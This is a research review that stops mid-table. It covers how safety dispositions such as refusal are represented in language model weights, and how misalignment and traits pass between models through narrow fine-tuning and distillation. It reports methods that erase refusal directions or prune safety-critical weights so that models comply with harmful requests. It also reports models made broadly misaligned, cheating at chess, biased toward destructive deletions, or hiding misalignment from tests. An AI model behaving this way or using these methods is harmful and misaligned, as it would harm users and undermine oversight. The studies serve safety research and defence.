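To find a direction for refusal, researchers run a model on many harmful and harmless requests, average its activations (the numbers that represent the input at a given layer) for each group, and subtract one average from the other. They then test whether strengthening this direction makes the model refuse and whether erasing it stops the model from refusing.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) strengthened and erased a direction linked to refusal in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Strengthening the direction made models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on tests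 of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test that includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, fell in all five, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues think this makes sense because those subjects are close to the ones that models refuse to discuss.

The method worked on the smallest model as well as the largest, so 1.8 billion parameters are enough for a refusal mechanism of this kind. But a single direction shows only that the refusal signal passes through a narrow channel. A model also has to understand a request before it can judge it harmful, and that may take many more weights than the refusal itself.

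*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two 2025 studies that found more than one direction involved in refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for recognising harm and another for refusing, and a model may still represent a request as harmful after someone has suppressed its refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of unclear ones, and found a different direction for each. Strengthening any of these directions nevertheless produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the categories share, with smaller sets that shape the style of each refusal. Refusal therefore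 still looks compact, but one direction does not capture all of it.

### Counting the weights

Pruning means setting chosen weights to zero. To find the weights behind a behaviour, researchers estimate how much the model's loss on examples of that behaviour would change if each weight were set to zero on its own. They exclude weights that are also important for ordinary tasks, prune the remaining weights with the largest estimated effects, and then test both the behaviour and general ability.

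Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, applied this to two Llama 2 chat models. Removing less than 3% of the weights raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to over 90%, while the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six general tests, originally 0.58, stayed above 0.5. Removing the weights most important for safety without sparing those that ordinary tasks also needed cut accuracy to about 0.35. So the 3% includes only weights that matter for safety but not for ordinary tasks. Christiano's ratio $r$, the extra size a model needs to be corrigible as well as capable, is meant to capture something similar, and these results would put it at about 0.03 for refusal.

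That estimate depends heavily on the method. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, chose the weights differently to suppress refusal in two newer models. The earlier method removed about 2,600 times as many weights as theirs and was no more effective.

| Model | Version | Harmful requests refused | Trivia questions answered correctly | Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) |
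|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Original | 85% | 68% | 4.6 |
| | Small set of weights removed | 6% | 67% | 3.0 |
| | Large set of weights removed | 11% | 63% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Original | 100% | 69% | 5.0 |
| | Small set of weights removed | 4% | 69% | 3.7 |
| | Large set of weights removed | 19% | 64% | 2.4 |

The researchers had to get past some refusals to measure the original models' explanations, so the last column allows only a rough comparison. The comparison still suggests that refusal is not entirely separate from understanding. After losing the larger set of weights, the Qwen model kept most of its trivia knowledge but gave absurd explanations of why requests were harmful. For example, it said a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous.

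Orgad and colleagues also looked for the weights that a model needs to produce harmful content. These made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model of 8 billion. In three models whose refusals the researchers had already disabled, removing these weights cut harmful output by 82% to 95% and lowered trivia accuracy by at most five points. Removing weights identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced other types, such as hate speech. However, after the removal, the Llama model refused 70% of ordinary questions about financial advice, up from 2%.

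These numbers measure how few weights must be removed to break a behaviour, and producing the behaviour may take far more. Orgad and colleagues found that a model left with only the weights they identified does not work at all. A student would need those weights and everything they depend on, so pruning can greatly underestimate what it takes to copy a behaviour into a network that lacks the rest.

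How compact a mechanism is also depends on how developers trained the model. Orgad and colleagues tested one open model, OLMo 3, after successive stages of training. With refusal disabled, they measured how much they could cut harmful output without losing more than 10 points of trivia accuracy. They could cut it by only 38.5% after the stage in which the model imitated written example answers, but by 94.1% after the next stage, which trained it to prefer good answers to bad ones. They caution that other changes in training might explain the difference. Distillation on a teacher's text resembles the imitation stage, so a student might learn to refuse as its teacher does without acquiring its teacher's deeper separation between harmful output and other abilities.

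### Narrow training and broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the same code came with an explanation that it was for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but only 6% on a wider set of 48.

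The rank of a weight change is one measure of how much a model has to change to acquire a disposition. Developers often adapt a model by adding a correction to its weight matrices, and the rank is the number of independent patterns in that correction. A rank-1 correction is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. For a 5,120-by-5,120 matrix, it takes 10,240 numbers, compared with 26 million for an arbitrary change. In a model with 14 billion parameters, that is less than one number per million parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which a single rank-1 correction was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

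The change can be so small because the model already contains most of what it needs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before the model had any chat training, the texts that activated this feature most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened single features of this kind in four open models and produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also adjusted such features in misaligned models, which brought the models almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found stories about villains and domination. The rank of the correction thus measures the change needed to select a character the model has already learned,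 and excludes the learning itself.

Nadaf looked for a compact representation of a disposition in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. The model read the same answer twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, and Nadaf recorded how its activations differed. For each of four subjects, including code and sport, four directions out of 5,120 summarised the difference. The directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance. Keeping these directions out of the model's activations during training on bad advice reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was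 being trained on, and Nadaf tested only one model.

Misalignment seems to take a similar form inside models trained on different narrow datasets. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which such models ended up with nearly the same direction for misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. They identified the five attention heads (small components that move information between words) that contributed most to misalignment in each copy, and three of these heads were the same in every copy. Restoring the original model's contributions from the five heads cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% after the financial training, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% after the medical training, so other components must also play a part.

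### Why the general disposition may be easier to learn

A model that learns to give reckless advice only about investments has to learn when to be reckless, which is unnecessary if it becomes reckless about everything. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn the broad solution because the training procedure finds it more easily. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training towards a narrow solution by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data as well while keeping better behaviour elsewhere.

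Orgad and colleagues removed a small set of weights before training models on bad advice. The models still learned to give bad advice but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. The same network can evidently learn the behaviour either narrowly or broadly, and ordinary training tends to reach the broad version first.

This could help or harm a student. If its teacher is careful in many situations, a modest set of examples might teach the student a general habit of care instead of a separate rule for each case. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) makes a similar case for rewarding good traits directly, so that they spread as bad ones do. In the same way, a few bad examples could give a student a broad bad habit. One explanation of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from unrelated data, also relies on a single direction that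 affects everything the student writes.

The evidence for a stable underlying disposition is weaker than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that small details of the training data had a large effect. Misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples, but this depended largely on the length of the responses. Once the lengths were evened out, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The researchers found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. Nadaf's own models also did not show the usual difference between training on insecure code and training on the same code written for a course. Models trained on the insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on the educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%.

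### Comparing dispositions with knowledge and skill

Knowledge appears to take up more of a model than a disposition does. The number of facts a model can memorise grows linearly with its size, whereas Arditi and colleagues could control refusal through one direction in models whose sizes differed by a factor of 40. Orgad and colleagues made a more direct comparison within single models by scoring the weights behind trivia answers the same way they had scored those behind harmful content. Removing the trivia weights also reduced harmful output in all three models, roughly in proportion to the lost accuracy. They could not find a small set of weights that held only factual knowledge.

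This difference supports part of Christiano's hope, but small models may be organised differently from large ones. When Orgad and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen2.5, they could not separate harmful output from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion they could, but with a significant loss of ability. The separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion. This may be because a small network has to use the same weights for many purposes. If so, a disposition that is compact and separate in the teacher might share most of its weights with ordinary skills in the student, and training on those skills would be more likely to disturb it. But the experiment measured the ability to produce harmful content, and a willingness to refuse may behave differently.

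Wei and colleagues measured both safety and general ability while shrinking a model. When they removed 10% of the weights at random, accuracy fell below 0.5 and safety declined noticeably. When they removed the weights that mattered least for safety, accuracy stayed above 0.5 and the model became slightly harder to manipulate. A compressed model can therefore keep both, at least if developers choose carefully which weights to remove. The experiment does not show whether safety or general ability would disappear first in a student that learns everything from its teacher.

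A small model can develop emergent misalignment, but may fail to do so when trained on insecure code. The three copies trained by Haseeb and Tahir had only 3 billion parameters, and they gave misaligned answers 39% to 51% of the time after training on bad advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 13 models on insecure code and found a correlation of 0.67 between size and the severity of the misalignment, mostly because of models above 200 billion parameters. Two of the smallest, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, barely changed. Small models may be unable to tell that the code is insecure, in which case nothing in the data would suggest a malicious author. None of these studies tested that explanation.

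A cleaner comparison would use one careful teacher and students of several sizes. For each student, researchers could find the lowest-rank correction that restores the teacher's caution and the lowest-rank correction that restores a lost skill. If caution needed a much lower-rank correction than the skill in every student, even the smallest, that would be good evidence that caution takes up less capacity.

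### Cheap to copy and cheap to overwrite

If a disposition depends on a few directions or weights, unrelated training can easily disturb it. Wei and colleagues tried to protect a model by freezing the weights that mattered most for safety while they trained it briefly on 100 ordinary instructions. The trained model complied with 94% of harmful requests without freezing, and with 89% when 67% of the weights were frozen. They suggest that training creates new routes around the old mechanism, so preserving the mechanism does not guarantee the behaviour.

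*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 adapted versions of one open model and 92 of another with the originals. In many risk categories, the adapted versions were riskier on average, although they often differed from one another by more than the average change. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found that training a model to stop refusing in one narrow area could also cause misalignment in others. These findings match the rise in compliance that Budathoki and colleagues saw after distillation on harmless data.

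A bad disposition is also compact, and may be harder to remove than to acquire. Nadaf tried three ways of editing a misaligned model's weights after training, and the disposition survived all of them. In one case it re-formed almost entirely inside the part of the weights that Nadaf had cleared. *Knowingly Wrong* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which further training on good data hid misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training. A hidden tendency of this kind is small, but a student can still inherit it from its teacher, perhaps more easily than it inherits some of the teacher's skills.

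### Applying a tendency correctly

Suppose a parent asks a gardening assistant which tall plants would suit a garden where toddlers play. A careful assistant will warn against foxgloves only if it knows they are poisonous. The tendency to warn about dangers may take up little capacity, but knowing which plants are dangerous requires a long list of facts, each of which the student rarely needs.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the teacher recognises 98% of dangers and warns about 99% of those it recognises, so it warns about 97% of all dangers. A student with the same tendency to warn recognises only 60% of dangers, so it warns about 59% of them. The share of dangers that pass without a warning rises from 3% to 41%, even though the student is as disposed to warn as the teacher.

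Orgad and colleagues found some evidence that recognising harm is less compact than refusing. They could reproduce the loss of refusal by removing weights in five to seven consecutive layers, or 11% to 16% of each model. When they tried to remove the Llama model's ability to detect harmful requests, its trivia accuracy and the coherence of its answers also declined. They could remove this ability from the Qwen model with much less damage, so the difference may not hold for models in general. If the difference exists in a given teacher, a student is likely to copy the teacher's refusals more easily than its ability to recognise harmful requests.

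### What these measurements leave open about motives

Finding a direction that controls a behaviour does not show what goal the behaviour serves. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction they call refusal might represent something else, such as harm or danger.

Emergent misalignment is equally hard to interpret. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm as well as for deception and manipulation, so when a model recommends a crime, the recommendation may be sarcastic rather than sincere. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) distinguishes two explanations that predict the same behaviour. Harmful training may amplify a hidden character, or it may undo safety training and return the model to its earlier state. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages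 the model's general ability to represent different characters, in which case some of the change in behaviour would be a loss of competence.

If a teacher's good behaviour comes from a thin layer of training over an indifferent model, a student may copy only that layer. If it comes from a stable character that shows in everything the teacher writes, the student has many more chances to learn it. Measuring the size of the mechanism does not show which of these explanations is right. An assistant might ask before deleting files to keep its overseer informed, or only because training penalised it for not asking. Either reason could produce an equally compact direction, and erasing that direction would stop the questions in both cases.

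## Experiments on traits that pass through unrelated training data

A student may acquire a disposition from its teacher's text even when a reader would see no trace of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in a 2025 paper, and *Nature* published a version in 2026. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another copy of the same model came to prefer owls after being trained on those lists. If good dispositions spread this way, a student could learn caution from ordinary answers as well as from the rare ones that require it. Harmful dispositions could also spread this way, and nobody would find them by reading the training data.

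### Numbers that carry a preference

Most experiments on subliminal learning follow the same steps.

1. Researchers give a language model a trait, usually through a system prompt, which is a standing instruction such as "You love cats." This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher answers thousands of requests that have nothing to do with the trait, such as continuing a list of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers delete every answer that mentions the trait or breaks the required format.
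4. A fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction, trains on the remaining answers. This is the student.
5. The researchers ask the student about its preferences and compare it with a control student, which trained on answers from a teacher without the trait.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) used models with 160 million parameters and measured the probability of the chosen animal after phrases such as "My favorite animal is the". When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The median gain among them was 35 percentage points.

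The effect is less regular in larger models. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Training on the teacher's numbers raised the probability of naming the animal by an average of 3.0 points, compared with 0.03 points for the controls. The gain was 9.1 points for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 0.8 points for a Llama model with 8 billion. Some traits did not transfer at all, and others rose during training and then fell.

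When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the teacher's answers, the student acquired much less of the trait, so the order of the numbers seemed to matter. But Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, based only on how often the teacher started a list with each number. In their small models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, compared with 5% to 36% in models with a billion parameters. In some models, much of the signal may come from the teacher using certain numbers slightly more often.

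The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found the same pattern for a skill. A Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters improved a Qwen student trained on its unrelated answers. A student from another family, Nemotron, got 9.8% of the letter-counting answers right before training on the same kind of data and 9.5% after. Nemotron could learn the skill, since it reached 80.9% when they trained it on letter counting directly.

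### Why a shared starting point helps

According to the summary in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, on any topic, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

A simplified version of the argument is short. Say the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change $\Delta$. On the training inputs, its outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output moves when each weight moves. If the student takes one step to reduce its squared error, with step size $\eta$, its weights change by $\eta J^{T}J\Delta$. The overlap between that change and the teacher's is

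$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{T} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the training outputs.

Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, which both start at zero. Its output on number prompts is $u + v/2$, and its liking for owls is $v$. The teacher has $u = 0$ and $v = 1$, so its output on number prompts is 0.5. Training the student to match that output moves $u$ twice as fast as $v$, until the student also outputs 0.5, with $u = 0.4$ and $v = 0.2$. The student now has a fifth of the teacher's liking for owls. In a different model, the weights that affect number outputs might not affect the liking for owls, and the same training would leave that liking unchanged.

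The theorem is consistent with the failure of traits to pass between model families, but it covers only small training steps and does not predict how much of a trait will pass. It also does not apply to a student smaller than its teacher, because the two have no weights in common. It does not show that the two models must start from the same weights, and later experiments found some transfer when they did not.

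### Entangled tokens and steering vectors

Two other explanations concern what the numbers contain. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier proposal by Zur and colleagues (2025) that some word pieces are "entangled". In a given model, raising the probability of "owl" might also raise the probability of a particular number, and vice versa. A student that learns to write that number more often would then also say "owl" more often.

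This predicts that removing the entangled numbers should stop the transfer, but when Schrodi and colleagues (2026) removed them, the trait still passed. They traced the signal to a small set of positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different next numbers. Blank and colleagues add that entanglement does not explain why a student that has learned to love cats never names a cat when asked for its least favourite animal.

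Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in a model's internal activations. They found that instructing the teacher to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding one such vector, and that training on the teacher's numbers produces a similar vector in the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, students trained on the resulting numbers acquired almost none of the trait. Adding the vector without the instruction was enough to pass the trait on. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

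The account also predicts which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals on one model. For four of them, adding the vector directly never made the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. Across all 16, the vector's effect on naming the animal had a correlation of 0.75 with transfer to the student. The vector also helped a model predict numbers written by a copy of itself far more than numbers written by a model from another family, which would explain why transfer usually fails between families.

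*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared both kinds of explanation with measured transfer among 30 traits at a time, in twelve settings. The correlation with transfer ranged from −0.13 to 0.44 for a score based on entangled word pieces, and from 0.35 to 0.81 for the effect of adding the teacher's vector to the model.

Two claims in the steering account have less support. Blank and colleagues could produce subliminal learning only with low-rank corrections to the weights and a training procedure that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Tang and colleagues produced it in a 160-million-parameter model without either, after raising the step size. They also could no longer detect the correlation with steering in their models once they accounted for how strongly the teacher held its preference, so the correlation may have a simpler cause.

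### Skills, triggers and a tendency to cheat

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether traits more complicated than a preference can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. In every case, the student started as a copy of the model they had used to make the teacher.

| What the teacher had learned | What the student trained on | Comparison | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a phrase | 11,000 answers to ordinary instructions | 27.3% right before training | 95.2% | 59.8% |
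| Predicting the outputs of a small random network | 250,000 lists of words and 10,000 ordinary answers | 0.27 for the best straight-line fit | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Answering in French when the prompt contains a woman's name | 90,000 lists of numbers | 0% for men's names | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Cheating at computer chess by tampering with the game | 100,000 lists of numbers | 10.9% of games before training | 100% | 58.3% |

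The second row shows how much of the variation in the outputs each model explained, where 1 is perfect. The random network could not have appeared in the student's earlier training, so the student acquired a small part of a new skill from lists of words. It did so only when trained on the teacher's probabilities. A student that saw only the words the teacher chose learned the required format of four numbers, but its numbers were no better than a constant guess.

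Of the traits tested, cheating at chess is the closest to a disposition that matters for safety. Students whose teachers had received random vectors instead of the cheating vector cheated no more than the original model, so training on numbers does not by itself produce cheating. The estimate is rough because each student played only 64 games.

The letter-counting student closed 48% of the gap to its teacher, and the chess students closed 53%. The similarity shows little about whether tendencies pass more easily than skills, because the experiments used different models, amounts of data and kinds of training signal.

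The skills are hard to explain with the simplest steering account. Dubiński and colleagues optimised a steering vector directly on the network task, and it matched the student's score of 0.39 on ordinary test inputs. On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, the vector's score dropped to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. Their vector acted at a single layer, so a more elaborate one might do better.

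*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) applies the design to agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by issuing commands. The researchers define deletion bias as a tendency to choose a destructive, irreversible action, such as deleting a file or an account, when neutral alternatives are available. They trained a teacher to delete on most tasks where deletion was an option. They then discarded the whole record of any task that contained a word for deletion or named a destructive tool, and trained students only on the rest. The students still acquired the tendency to delete. It is harder to be sure that these records had no visible connection with the trait than it is with lists of numbers, because the records are richer and a filter based on words could miss a destructive step with a harmless name, such as overwriting a file.

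### How much of a trait passes on

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two 7-billion-parameter models by increasing degrees. Each weakened teacher answered harmless requests, and a student that began as the original model trained on the answers. The transfer ratio compares the change in the student with the change in the teacher:

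$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's compliance} - \text{control student's compliance}}{\text{weakened teacher's compliance} - \text{original teacher's compliance}}$$

A ratio of 0 means nothing passed, and a ratio of 1 means everything did. König and colleagues measured compliance on 100 harmful requests.

| Weakening of the teacher | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Ratio | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio |
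|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | | 4% | 6% | |
| Mild | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had lost almost all its refusals, while the Qwen student got worse at every step. König and colleagues suggest that the Llama model's original safety training competes with the signal from the teacher. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's answers were incoherent, so the last Llama ratio is less reliable than the one before it.

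The students' training text was ordinary prose, and a teacher that refuses less may also give fewer warnings in its harmless answers, so some of what passed to the students may have been visible in the text. Unlike Dubiński and colleagues, König and colleagues did not test students of teachers altered in an unrelated way, so a general disturbance of the teacher may account for part of the effect. All their teachers were less safe than the original, so the experiments don't show whether a teacher altered to be more careful would pass on its caution at a similar rate.

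The student often acquires a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same one. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers preferences for colours, cities and animals, and measured how much the student's probability rose for every item in the same category. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of naming green by more than its probability of naming emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, the probability of some other item rose more than that of the teacher's preferred item, and in 508 of those cases the other item belonged to the same group, such as a related colour. Early in training, the probabilities of all the similar items rose together, and the differences between them emerged later.

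A student that copies its teacher's safety habit imprecisely might do harm, though an imprecise preference for emerald does not. If the teacher asks before irreversible steps, the student might ask before every step, or might only be polite.

### Keeping unwanted traits out

Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to teach a student a task without passing on the teacher's trait. They added a penalty on the KL divergence between the student and its starting model, held it at full strength for the first third of training, and then reduced it steadily to zero. Teachers with a favourite animal wrote worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and students trained on them with or without the penalty. On average, the penalty reduced the gain in the trait from 3.3 points to 0.9 and the gain in mathematics from 23.0 to 22.2. The Llama model gained 7.3 points less in mathematics with the penalty. Applying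 the penalty only late in training worked less well, probably because the student had already acquired the trait. Rewording the data or freezing some of the student's layers gave less consistent results.

A developer who uses this penalty has to trust the student's starting model, because the penalty keeps the student close to it in every respect. The penalty would also make it harder to train into the student a good disposition that the teacher has and the starting model lacks.

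Egan and colleagues point out that other defences depend on knowing which trait to look for, and a developer who knew that could test for it directly. Their method does not need this knowledge. They have one teacher write several different datasets, train a copy of the same model on each, and compare the changes in the weights. A trait that the teacher puts into every dataset should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the changes from the skills each dataset teaches should vary. To pick out the consistent changes, they divide the average change by its variation.

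In an invented example, three datasets move a model by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 along the direction of a trait, and by 2, 8 and 5 along the direction of a skill. The skill has the larger average, 5 against 1, but its variance is 6 and the trait's is 0.02. Dividing the average by the variance therefore gives the trait a score of 50 and the skill 0.8. Researchers can then amplify the direction they have found to see what it does, and subtract it if they don't want it. For animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter model, subtracting the direction removed the trait with almost no loss of skill.

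The method returns a direction whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also assumes that the trait is unrelated to the tasks. A habit of checking one's own work would violate that assumption, because it helps more with some tasks than with others.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search the training data for the trait. They show that, with unlimited data, the instruction that best predicts the teacher's answers is the one the teacher received. Their search for such an instruction produced text that named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Some of these texts named the animal even when a student trained on the same data had not acquired the preference. When they changed how those students were trained, some did acquire it. The absence of a trait in a student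 is therefore weak evidence that its training data are free of it.

### A student that starts from scratch

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied hidden abilities instead of hidden preferences. Developers sometimes use unlearning to try to remove a dangerous ability from a model. The ability usually returns after a little further training, which suggests that unlearning only suppresses it.

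Lee and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another model on arithmetic. In each case, they then trained two students to match a model that had never learned the unwanted ability (Korean, or multiplication and division). One student started from the weights of the model that had the ability, and the other from random weights. Both came to match the target model's outputs almost perfectly. When the researchers then trained both students on the missing material, the first recovered the ability quickly, and the second learned it about as slowly as a model that had never had it.

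The same thing happened when the teacher was a model that had gone through unlearning. A student that started from random weights learned the teacher's wanted abilities and was much slower to relearn the unwanted one. The benefit was smaller when unlearning had worked poorly. With one method, the arithmetic teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the best method, and its student relearned faster.

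Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried partially damaging the suppressed model's weights and then repairing them by distillation. More damage made the suppressed ability harder to recover but took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of retraining from scratch on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation.

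These results are almost the reverse of subliminal learning, in which a student that starts from its teacher's weights can pick up a trait that the outputs do not visibly show. Here, a student that starts from random weights can miss an ability that the teacher's outputs do not show. Most commercial students start from neither their teacher's weights nor random ones, because they are trained on large amounts of text before distillation. Such a student may have the unwanted ability from that earlier training, and copying a teacher that lacks it would not remove it.

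Lee and colleagues' student models had the same architecture as their teachers, so limited capacity did not cause the loss. The researchers tested an ability that the teachers had stopped using. A good disposition that rarely affects a teacher's outputs might disappear in the same way, but they did not test this.

### Smaller students

Nearly all of these students were as large as their teachers. The experiments show that a disposition can pass through unrelated data, but they don't show whether it would survive in a student too small to copy everything else. Lists of numbers contain little else to learn, so a weak signal about owls has less competition than it would in a small student learning many things at once.

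Tang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on size. They trained students on number lists under many settings and counted the students that showed a stronger preference for the teacher's preferred animal than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, 160 million parameters | 97% | 35.3 points |
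| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different model families, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between the two sizes was real but weak. The researchers counted 1,703 students above every control, where chance would rarely give more than 401. Transfer between sizes was no weaker than transfer between two models of the same size that started from different weights, so most of the loss seems to come from the different starting point, which every smaller student has. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general ability.

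In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation with the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little of it from any of them.

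The same small model readily acquired the preference from a teacher built on itself, so it was capable of holding it. This result therefore doesn't show that students lose dispositions because they are small. A larger teacher also predicts ordinary text better than the small student does, so most of the student's training loss may come from ordinary words, and training would use its capacity there. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also found that transfer between models of equal size differed greatly depending on which one was the teacher, so size may not be the cause.

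Some of the transfer between sizes may not be strictly subliminal, because the teacher assigns a probability to the word "bear" even in a sentence about something else. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one, though a little still passed between copies of the same model.

In Yanagisawa and colleagues' experiments with number lists, larger students gained more of the trait. The average gain was −0.2 points for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 3.4 for one with 3 billion and 9.1 for one with 7 billion. But the larger students also had larger teachers, which may give a clearer signal. Tang and colleagues' 160-million-parameter models acquired preferences strongly, which also counts against a simple rule that small models are less receptive.

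In most of these experiments, the student already had what it needed to express the trait. Tang and colleagues chose animals that their models already tended to name, so that training would strengthen an existing preference. Dubiński and colleagues found stronger transfer for letter counting, which their model could already do a little, than for the random network, which was new to it. A small student may therefore pick up little of its teacher's caution about irreversible steps if it has no clear idea of what makes a step irreversible.

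## Evidence from distilled models already released

Researchers made most of the students described so far in order to study them. Companies also release distilled models for people to use, and outsiders can test those. Their developers chose the training data to make the models useful, so a change in safety is a side effect of ordinary practice. But outsiders cannot repeat the training with one thing changed, and they often don't know what the model learned from.

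In one of the better-documented cases, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its 671-billion-parameter model R1 with six student models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it had trained on text written by R1. R1 is a reasoning model, a model that writes out long working before it answers.

### Three ways to make a reasoning model

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reasoning models with five instruction-tuned ones, which had ordinary training in following requests. Three of the reasoning models were trained on worked examples of reasoning, and three with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The other four were distilled from R1 and have 1.5, 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The table shows averages for each group.

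| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Worked examples | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 |
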